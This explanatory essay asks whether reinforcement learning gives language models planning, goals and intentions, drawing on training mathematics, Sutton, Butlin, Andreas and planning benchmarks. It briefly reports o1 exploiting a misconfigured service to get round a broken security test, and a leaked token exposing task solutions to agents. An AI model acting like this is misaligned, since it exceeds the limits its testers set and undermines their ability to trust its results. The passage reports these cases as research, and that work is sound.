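# Does reinforcement learning give language models planning and intention?

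## How language models are trained, and what planning means

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have had further training. Developers now run such models as agents, which search the web, write and execute code, and carry out tasks with many steps. Much of this behaviour looks planned and purposeful, and researchers disagree about whether it is. On one common view, learning to predict text can only teach a model to imitate planning and purpose, while reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for results, could make them real. Judging that view requires knowing how the training works and defining planning strictly enough that a system could fail to meet the definition.

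### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training starts with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. Take the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a prompt that Lambert uses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training. Suppose the next word in the training text is "George". The network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take apart step by step, has 50,257 of them. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

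$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the network gave "George" a probability of 0.05, that token would add about 3.0 to the loss, compared with about 0.22 at a probability of 0.8. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, the training program makes those changes, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or leads to any particular outcome. The right answer is always the token the writer used, which is why *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, the RL term for copying recorded behaviour.

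A network that has had only this training is called a base model. Lambert prints what one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, produced from the prompt about 2006. It begins with George W. Bush, which is correct, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. This is a poor answer but a more reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, since a page containing that phrase may well be a list of miscellaneous facts.

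Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers assemble questions with good answers, for example "Who was president of the United States in 2006?" followed by "George W. Bush" and a marker that ends the turn, and train the network to predict the answers. After enough of these pairs, the model gives the name and stops. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, summarizes this stage as teaching form. The model is still learning by imitation, and its own attempts play no part in the training.

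### Reinforcement learning

In RL the model's own attempts become the training material. The vocabulary comes from older work on games and robots, and Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, set out how it carries over. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model itself, because it maps the text so far to probabilities over next tokens. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a person or a program gives the answer a reward $r$, and training moves the parameters in this direction:

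$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the model samples. The last term is the change in the parameters that would make the answer $y$ more probable. The difference in front of it sets the size and sign of the step. The baseline $b$ is roughly the score to expect on this prompt, so answers become more likely if they score above it and less likely if they score below it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula, with a human-written answer in place of $y$ and the difference fixed at 1. The policy gradient update is therefore similar to supervised fine-tuning, except that the model learns from its own answers, copying the better ones and moving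 away from the worse ones.

If the model samples four answers to the question about 2006 and only one names George W. Bush, a checker scores that answer 1 and the others 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the variant that DeepSeek-R1 made popular in 2025, subtracts a baseline, the group's average score, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's weight, including tokens that had nothing to do with its success. An older variant, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes its baseline from a second network that estimates the expected reward, and clips each update so that the policy cannot change too much at once. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which textbooks usually cover alongside these methods, is not RL in the sense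 used here, because the model learns from a fixed file of preferred and rejected answers instead of outputs it produces itself.

If all four answers are wrong, the model has no difference between them to learn from. Clay and colleagues show this effect in a toy task that rewards a model only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training. It made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. Clay and colleagues found that when the reward gives accurate partial credit for near misses, RL can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

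The reward can come from human preferences or from a check on the outcome. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the policy trains against that reward model. People might prefer a full sentence with Bush's dates in office to a bare name. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome by comparing the answer with the correct name, running tests on code, or checking the final number in a mathematics problem. Verma calls the first method a lesson in taste and the second a lesson in judgment. A plan that reads well but doesn't work can get a high preference score, but it fails a check on the outcome. Outcome checks don't reward planning itself, though, because a model that remembers the answer gets the same reward as one that works it out.

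Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the model it started as, which keeps the language fluent and makes the reward harder to game. Clay and colleagues conclude from this penalty that RL redistributes probability among behaviours the model learned in pretraining. That conclusion is sound where developers use the penalty, but they do not always use it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on training six open models, describes RL runs without it.

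### How reasoning models and agents are trained today

Applying outcome rewards to long answers produces a reasoning model. The model writes a chain of thought and then a final answer. The checker typically grades only the final answer, so no one has to grade the individual steps, and the reward or penalty applies to everything the model wrote.

The same idea applies to agents, which act over many turns. Zhang and colleagues contrast preference training, where an episode consists of one prompt and one response, with agentic RL, where the model acts, receives a result it could not fully predict, and acts again. (Their definition of agentic RL includes giving models the capacity to plan, which is the point in dispute.) In the K2 Team's setup for its search agent, the model would approach the question about 2006 by writing some reasoning and issuing a search query. It would get back a handful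 of titles and snippets, open one of the pages, and submit an answer, which another language model would compare with the known one. The real tasks need several searches that build on each other, and the training program runs 32 attempts at each task. For tool use, the model works on a real database, sometimes with a second model playing the customer, and the reward depends partly on the database's final state.

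The reward depends on the outcome, however the model reaches it. The K2 Team discovered that an access token in its test environments had accidentally exposed its private code repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

Developers don't always follow the textbook order of training stages. For its largest model, the K2 Team used RL to train five specialists, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It averaged their weights to make a single network, then returned to supervised fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps. RL took 4.7 days and the later fine-tuning took 8.6 days. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes more than ten specialists, each trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO. DeepSeek combined them by distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns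 to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. The final model therefore acquired the effects of the specialists' RL by imitation. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek also replaced the separate reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against written rubrics and is trained with RL to do so. When the finished model uses tools, it keeps its earlier reasoning in the text throughout the conversation, so a plan it wrote at the start can still affect what it does fifty steps later.

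Pretraining has also changed, which complicates comparisons between a base model and its RL-trained successor. The K2 Team observed that web text rarely shows behaviour such as planning under constraints, so they had a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, write text that does. The resulting collection contains 290 million documents, or 898 billion tokens, of plans with risks, timelines and fixed budgets. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining data are synthetic. A base model trained on such data has learned from a great deal of text written by models that had already gone through RL, so if it plans well, that is weak evidence about what a model can learn from predicting human writing.

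### What planning is

Zhang and colleagues define planning as deliberation over a sequence of actions to achieve a goal, which is close to ordinary usage but leaves "deliberation" unexplained. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out testable conditions to find out whether a small game-playing network plans. They say a system plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. The rest of this report uses a shorter version, in which planning means choosing present actions because of what the system represents them as leading to later.

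The word "because" in the definition excludes a system that accurately forecasts where its actions lead but acts for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The representation of later outcomes may be in the model's written text (explicit planning) or only in the network's internal activity (latent planning). *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means representing competing plans and selecting among them. Under the definition used here, a system that considers only one course of action, and takes it because of where it leads, is planning without searching.

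Recalling a stored plan and acting from habit both look like planning from the outside. A driver who follows directions a friend gave him last year is carrying out a plan that somebody once worked out, but he now makes each turn from memory. A language model that supplies a three-day itinerary for Rome may be doing the same with the many itineraries in its pretraining data. Someone who sets off for the beach on a Saturday and finds himself on the road to the office is acting from a habit that past results formed, without using any representation of today's results to choose his route.

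A system can also succeed without planning by following a recipe known to work. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) mentions a machine that the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built in 1914. It played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved. It followed an explicit set of rules and did not examine any line of play. The border between following a recipe and planning is not perfectly sharp. Shannon also mentions a machine for the matchstick game Nim, where a simple formula tells which positions are won. Such a machine can apply the formula to every position it could move to and pick the best. This barely meets the definition of planning above, because the machine looks only one move ahead and uses the formula instead of examining the rest of the game.

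A changed situation often distinguishes planning from memorised directions, habits and recipes. If a road is closed, a driver who is planning takes another because the predicted result of the old route has changed. A driver following memorised directions still drives to the barrier. A habit persists until repeated bad results weaken it, and a recipe still works as long as its rules happen to cover the new case.

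### The chess program and the lookup table

The chess program Shannon proposed is a clear example of planning. It lists its possible moves and the opponent's replies to each, then scores the resulting positions with a rough formula in which a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move whose worst case is least bad. In Shannon's worked example, the three available moves have worst cases of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first. If the scores changed so that another move had the best worst case, it would play that move instead. The program meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, and it is clear how it meets each one.

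Shannon also considers a "dictionary" that lists every possible position, about $10^{43}$ of them, with the correct move beside each, but dismisses it as unbuildable. At its turn the machine "merely looks up the position and makes the indicated move". If the search program had filled in all the entries, the two machines would play the same moves in every game. The table would still plan nothing, because it represents no later position when it moves. The planning took place earlier, when the search program computed the entries.

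The distinction between the search program and the table matters because they behave identically only as long as the game stays the same. Shannon discusses a variant of chess in which a player may pass. The search program could play it once "pass" was added to its list of legal moves, but the table would have to be compiled again from the beginning. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) also treats improving with more computation, and no new data, as an essential property of planning. Given an extra minute, the search program can look a move deeper, while the table would choose the same move. Whether a machine plans therefore depends partly on how it would behave in circumstances that may never arise and partly on what goes on inside it, so a record of good moves is not enough to settle the question.

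No language model could be Shannon's table, which needs $10^{43}$ entries. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or about $10^{11}$. A model that solves a wide range of unfamiliar problems must therefore use some computation that generalises. That computation might be planning, or it might be a set of recipes and habits broad enough to look like planning. On familiar problems, the model might also simply retrieve a stored answer.

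### Model-based and model-free learning

RL researchers draw a related distinction between methods that use a model of the environment and methods that don't. "Model" here means a world model, not a language model. In lecture slides for a university RL course, Machado defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions, and planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. Model-based RL learns or is given a world model and plans with it, while model-free RL adjusts the policy directly from rewards. After a few mornings stuck in traffic on the ring road, a model-free driver becomes less inclined to take it, while a model-based driver corrects their map and works out the route again. Machado's definition of planning also covers computation done during training, long before any decision. This report, like Bush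 and colleagues' work, uses the word only for planning that happens when the system acts.

PPO and GRPO are model-free, meaning that the policy-gradient formula contains no prediction of what the environment will do. The term describes only the learning rule, so a network trained this way could still plan. If predicting consequences helps to earn reward, model-free training might produce a network that predicts them internally. For this reason, Bush and colleagues dropped the traditional requirement of an explicit world model and required only that the system predict consequences by some means.

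Pretraining teaches a language model only to predict text, and that text contains many actions followed by their results, in sources such as stories, repair manuals and records of games. The model therefore gets direct practice in forecasting what follows an action, which is one of the two abilities that planning combines. RL for agents gives direct practice in the other, choosing the action. In *K2-Horizon*, for example, the update applies only to tokens that the model wrote, and the program masks out whatever the tools sent back.

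### Goals and intentions

As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about even when circumstances change. An intention is a commitment to do something, which then guides and constrains later thought and action. Philosophers dispute both notions, but these rough definitions are enough to show that planning, having a goal and intending need not occur together.

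Torres y Quevedo's machine reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does, so it has at least a rudimentary goal, but it does no planning. Shannon's search program plans, and its play is organised around winning, but it doesn't commit to a plan, because after each move it discards the line it had calculated and starts again. A security consultant who works out how a burglar would get into a museum plans in detail but has no goal of stealing anything and no intention of going in. A man who has firmly decided to visit his sister in the spring has an intention, even if he hasn't yet thought about how he will get there.

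## The argument that prediction lacks goals and reinforcement learning supplies them

The argument that only RL can give a language model goals starts from the difference between what pretraining and RL score. In numbered steps:

1. Pretraining does not train a model on the consequences of its outputs.
2. Without consequences, nothing is better or worse for the model to do, so it has no goal.
3. RL scores the consequences of outputs.
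4. RL can therefore produce goals.
5. Planning and intention come with the goals.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the philosopher Patrick Butlin have both defended versions of the first four steps, on different grounds, but neither defends the fifth.

### Sutton's version

Sutton, a founder of RL and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, made his case in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He starts from the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and says that a system without goals merely behaves. Language models, he argues, learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", and these examples don't show whether the person should have done it. In his view, a model therefore has no standard for a good reply, whereas RL provides one because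 the right thing to say is whatever gets reward.

Patel answered that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive or change the world. He also denied that language models have a world model. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens.

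Patel then said that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof" and that developers in some way give them that goal. He thought the physical world was different, because there a system has to learn the consequences of its actions and can't simply compute them.

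That concession is hard to reconcile with his reply about tokens. Finding a proof doesn't change the outside world any more than predicting a token does. It differs from predicting a token because each line of an attempted proof changes what the model has to work with next, and a checker evaluates the finished attempt. If a model can have the goal of finding a proof, having a goal can't require changing anything outside the model's own text.

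By August 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two appeared on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton still called having a goal "a central part of the mind", but his main complaint was that today's models stop learning when their training ends. He put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more favorable than his remark to Patel that language is a small veneer on its surface.

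Sutton concedes still more in a speech covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argues that pure generative models don't evaluate what they generate. He then lists systems that he says do and are capable of true discovery, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code is built on a language model and can run its code to see whether it works. Sutton's criticism therefore applies to models that only generate, not to everything developers have built on top of them.

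### Butlin on instrumental value

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks why a system trained with RL seems to be an agent, meaning something that acts, when an image classifier does not. Both learn and can do well or badly, but a heart can also do well or badly at its function without pursuing a goal. Butlin answers that RL is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

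His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each action $a$ in each situation $s$, DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking that action and playing on. After each action it corrects its estimate by the temporal difference error:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that just arrived, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose that in the first room of a game the player can take either a coin worth 1 point or a key worth nothing, and that the key opens a chest worth 10 points in the next room. All the estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each correction removes the whole error. The first time the network takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the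 estimate for the key stays at zero. Opening the chest then gives an error of 10, and the estimate for opening it rises to 10. The next time the network takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. From then on the estimate is 9 for the key and at most 1 for the coin, so the network takes the key. It does this because the key leads to the chest, even though its calculation at that moment contains no prediction of a chest.

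Supervised learning cannot discover the value of the key in this way. Each example specifies the correct output for one input, and the output has no effect on which input comes next. Pretraining has the same form, so Butlin concludes that base models are not agents. He thinks the way people use these models hides this. When a model writes a paragraph, every word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it seems the model could choose one word to set up a later one. During pretraining, however, the next word comes from the corpus regardless of what the model predicted. To choose one word for the sake of a later one, a model needs training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and it needs some way to evaluate whole sequences.

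RL on long answers appears to meet both conditions. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, but does not say whether it qualifies as an agent. He does count an older RL method called Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, and GRPO resembles it. Both run an episode to its end and then use the total reward to adjust the earlier actions.

A network could also learn to take the key by copying recordings of DQN. Butlin denies that such a mimic is an agent, because only the process that produced the recordings, and not the mimic's own training, was sensitive to what the key was for. DeepSeek-V4 got the abilities of its RL-trained specialists by distillation, so Butlin's account awkwardly implies that the specialists are agents and the finished model is largely a mimic, even if they behave identically. Knowing this does little to help people predict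 what the finished model will do next. Its history can explain where a disposition came from, but people would still have to test how the model behaves when the situation changes.

Butlin makes clear that his notion of a "goal" is also thin. He doesn't mean what a person has in mind when acting, or what separates an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. If the engineers freeze DQN's weights after training and somebody then empties the chest, the network will keep taking the key indefinitely. It still has a goal in Butlin's sense, but it has only a habit under the stricter working definition, which requires behaviour to adapt when circumstances change.

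### The same premise with opposite recommendations

Sutton thinks goals and intelligence arise when a system learns from the results of its own actions, so he believes developers should train systems this way. Others accept much of his account of what this training does but see it as a reason for alarm.

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues instead propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. It would produce theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It could also help guard against harm from other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would do harm, and the action would be blocked if that chance exceeded a threshold.

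However, Bengio and his colleagues do not think ordinary pretraining is safe. They worry about AI that learns to please people, but also about AI that learns to imitate them, because a good imitation of a person might include human goals such as self-preservation. They accept that a predictor can lack goals but deny that a predictor of human writing necessarily does. Whether a predictor lacks goals would then depend on what it learns to predict and for what use.

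Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will make it act as if it wants things, because persistence and getting around obstacles help with almost any task. Their example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a secret file, but the server had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured service that controlled the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the file. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that the AI's designers did not intend, and believe a superhuman AI with such goals would kill everyone.

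The o1 case is good evidence that a language model can work around an obstacle its testers hadn't planned, but much weaker evidence that RL was the cause. To test that, someone would have to run the same network on the same broken test before its RL training and see whether it also found a workaround.

### Patel's replies

In the interview, and again in a written reply that October, Patel argued that imitation and RL are continuous with each other. Predicting a token is RL with a very short horizon, because the model makes a guess and finds out how good it was. The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose the model samples one token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the actual next token $x_t$, and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is then just the probability it gave to $x_t$, and the gradient of that probability is

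$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The last factor is the ordinary pretraining update for that token. One-token RL therefore pushes the parameters in the same direction as pretraining and only changes the size of the step. If the model gave "George" a probability of 0.05, the step is a twentieth as large.

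But when an episode lasts one token, the model's guess doesn't affect what it reads next, so the model can't learn to make one guess for the sake of another. For the same reason, Butlin says that RL systems built for multi-armed bandit problems are not generally agents. Such a system chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts, like slot machines. It learns from reward, but its choices never change the situation it faces. RL therefore scores consequences in the relevant sense only if episodes are long enough for one output to affect what the system can do next.

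Patel also objected to Sutton's claim that language models don't predict what will happen. He pointed out that a model will give a prediction if asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton said that this was not a prediction in the substantive sense, because the model would not adjust if it turned out to be wrong. Patel countered with chains of thought in which a model tries one approach to a problem, notices that it is failing and starts again.

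Sutton is right that the network's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, but he is wrong if he means that the model's behaviour does too. When a coding agent's test fails, the error message becomes part of its input and can affect what it writes next. Fixed parameters also aren't enough to rule out a goal. AlphaGo did not update its networks between moves in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, yet Sutton counts it among the systems capable of true discovery. Butlin says that a system that can no longer learn is still an agent if the right kind of learning produced its behaviour.

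Patel and Sutton also argued about whether pretraining is a useful start for RL. Patel described it as a prior, a stock of reasonable first attempts that lets a model get some answers right, so that RL has something to reinforce. The toy experiment by Clay and colleagues shows why that matters, since the model that almost never produced the rewarded quotation never learned it. Sutton objected that prior knowledge has to be about something, and that without a right answer there is nothing for it to be about. But he added that in RL, where reward defines the right answer, people can supply prior knowledge and the system can check it. This describes fairly well what happens when developers apply RL to a base model. His remaining objection is historical, that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and are overtaken by methods that learn from experience. He may be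 right, but that doesn't affect whether a model trained in both ways has goals.

One of Patel's arguments supports the opposing view better than his own. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, a skill with so many steps that no one could reason it out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The apprentice hunter learns the method by imitation, but he was already hungry, so the example doesn't show that imitation can supply a goal.

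### Purposes in the training text

The second step of the argument, that nothing is better or worse for a predictor to do, is too strong, because the pretraining loss is an exact standard of success. Butlin's distinction between functions and goals accounts for this standard better than Sutton's claim that there is no right thing to say. A base model can perform its function well or badly, but its training includes no standard for what its text should bring about.

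Another objection is that predicting what purposeful writers will say requires representing their purposes, as Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in the 2022 paper *Language Models as Agent Models*. People usually write to get something done, and what they want affects what they write next. Suppose a letter opens with the dates when somebody bought a kettle and when it broke. A model that can tell the writer wants a refund will expect a mention of the receipt and a request for money. If the same dates open a comic essay about kitchen appliances, a mention of the receipt is much less likely. The pretraining loss has no term for what writers want, but a model that infers it will make better predictions.

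Andreas drew on an experiment that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. They trained a network only to predict the next character in millions of Amazon product reviews, and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they held that unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, it produced favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively. Because the network had no RL training, the experiment shows that prediction alone can produce an internal representation of what a writer is trying to convey, and that this representation affects what the network writes.

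However, a reviewer's opinion of a product is hardly a purpose. The network did not need to represent what the review was meant to achieve, such as warning off other buyers, or to choose words because they were likely to achieve it. Andreas himself described language models only as models of intentional communication in a narrow sense, and as possible building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

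Even so, his argument changes what RL is needed to explain. If a base model can represent the aims of many kinds of writer and write accordingly, a prompt may be enough to make it behave purposefully for a while, and a different prompt will replace that purpose with another. (Whether a purpose that a model takes on with a role is its own is a separate question.) RL might then make one of these purposes much more stable instead of creating a new one. If RL creates a goal, no prompt should make the base model behave as if it had that goal. If RL selects a goal that was already available, some prompts should produce the behaviour in the base model, and RL should make it appear more often and under more conditions.

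RL may not be the only way to add what prediction lacks. Butlin imagines a chatbot built on a base model that has learned from human dialogue and can predict how a user would respond to each thing it might say. If the chatbot could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its words accordingly, he says, it could act for instrumental reasons. Most of the knowledge it would need for this comes from prediction.

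### Why planning, goals and intention need separate evidence

The people who defend the earlier steps of the argument offer little support for the last one, from goals to planning and intention. DQN has a goal in Butlin's sense, but it takes the key without looking ahead. Monte Carlo control doesn't require a system to represent which states its actions lead to. On Butlin's account, a system can also plan without having a goal. He denies that calculating the best actions from a model supplied by its programmer is enough to make a program an agent, since the program has learned nothing. Shannon's chess program would not count as an agent for that reason, though it is a clear case of planning.

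Sutton also treats planning as an additional requirement. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of his design for an intelligent agent, lists world models and planning among the things AI still needs. When he described the parts of an agent to Patel, he separated the policy, which chooses actions, from the transition model, which predicts their results. He said that an agent learns the transition model by doing things and seeing what happens, and that reward is only a small part of what it learns from. The K2 Team's RL for agents leaves out most of this learning from results, because the update skips the tokens that the tools send back. If K2's models can predict what a search or a database command will return, they probably learned much of that ability from predicting text.

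So evidence that RL gave a model a goal would not show that the model plans. To show planning, researchers need to find that the model represents later outcomes and that those representations affect what it does now. Models trained only to predict text might pass this test, and researchers have checked them for signs of looking ahead.

To test whether a model has a goal, researchers can change the circumstances and see whether it still brings about the same outcome by other means. High reward in training can't settle the question, because a model can earn reward while pursuing something that only happened to accompany the reward.

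Evidence of intention has to come from a model's behavior over time, because a model could choose every action for the sake of a distant result and still commit to nothing if it reconsidered the whole problem at each step. Suppose a model arranging a trip decides on the train. If it has formed an intention, it should then stop comparing flights, look up departure times, and turn down a dinner reservation that would make the traveler miss the last train, unless it learns something that gives it a reason to reconsider.

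## Whether models can produce plans that work

For some planning problems, a short program can check whether a list of moves reaches the goal. Researchers have tested language models on such problems since 2022. The early models failed most of them, but the best recent ones solve more than leading programs built for planning. These results don't establish how the models find their plans.

### Problems with a checkable answer

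Automated planning is the branch of AI that builds planners, programs that find sequences of actions. Its basic kind of problem, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, set out formally, consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. The domain lists the possible facts and the available actions. Every action $a$ has preconditions, $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. If all the preconditions hold in state $s$, taking the action leads to the state

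$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal. A checking program applies the actions one at a time and rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions fail. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the plan or how they found it. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which both planners and checkers can read.

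Blocksworld is the standard small example. Some blocks stand on a table, and a hand can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack a block from another, or stack it on another. It can only move a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose the yellow block is on the red one and the blue block stands beside them. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. Six actions are enough:

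| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from red | Hand empty, yellow clear and on red | Hand holds yellow, red clear |
| Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow clear and on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up blue | Hand empty, blue clear and on the table | Hand holds blue |
| Stack blue on yellow | Hand holds blue, yellow clear | Blue clear and on yellow, hand empty |
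| Pick up red | Hand empty, red clear and on the table | Hand holds red |
| Stack red on blue | Hand holds red, blue clear | Red on blue, hand empty, goal reached |

Working on one half of the goal at a time goes wrong here. Starting with red on blue means taking red off again to move blue, and starting with blue on yellow leaves both of them on top of red. The efficient plan begins by moving yellow to the table, which makes both halves of the goal possible although it achieves neither.

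A typical planner finds such a plan by search. It keeps a list of the states it has reached, with an estimate of how far each one is from the goal. It takes the most promising state, works out which state each available action would lead to, adds the new states to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The search is trivial with three blocks, which have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million, and the planner then depends on good estimates.

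Blocksworld also has a recipe that needs no search, which is to move every block to the table and then build each stack from the bottom up. In the example, this recipe gives the same six actions listed in the table above, so you can't tell from the plan alone whether search or the recipe produced it.

### PlanBench and the obfuscated tasks

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because most claims about planning in language models rested on everyday tasks, where a model might be retrieving what it had read instead of planning. Their software generates problems in Blocksworld and in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, and translates them into English. The model reads the rules and one solved example, then tries to solve a new problem. Other tests include checking a plan and replanning after an unexpected change.

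GPT-4 solved about a third of the 600 Blocksworld problems. In one success that Valmeekam and colleagues print, the goal was to put the orange block on the red one. Red was already clear, but GPT-4 moved it from the blue block to the table first, so its plan took six steps when four were enough. The checker accepted the plan because it reached the goal. A recipe of first moving every block to the table would produce the same wasted steps.

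To separate planning from retrieval, the PlanBench team also replaced the names in the problems with misleading words or random strings. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the misleading words: "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and holding a block is "pain". In the prompt reproduced in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and afterwards the object has pain. The logic is unchanged, so a planner works exactly as before. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with the misleading words and 12 of 600 with random strings.

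These scores don't prove that GPT-4 was only retrieving. Most people would also do worse if they had to remember that "harmony" means an empty hand, and a solver that can plan may still lose track of strange vocabulary. Failure on an obfuscated task is therefore ambiguous, though success is strong evidence that the solver doesn't depend on familiar names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* gives a clearer case of dependence on training data. Its language model, trained on example plans, produced no valid plans on obfuscated Blocksworld. Instead of the renamed actions, it tended to write the original Blocksworld ones, which were not in the rules it was given.

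The first big improvement came with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested the preview version within weeks of its release. It solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the problems with the misleading words, where no earlier model had reached 5%. However, it solved fewer than a quarter of a set of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

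*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems in five domains. The two best, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its chain of thought switched on, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all but two. The models did well at stacking blocks and running an elevator but badly at controlling a robot bartender, which requires keeping track of which glasses are clean and which hands are full. The problems came from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014, so the models may have seen them in training, and Goebel and Zips could not tell whether the successes came from reasoning or recall.

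### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the reply

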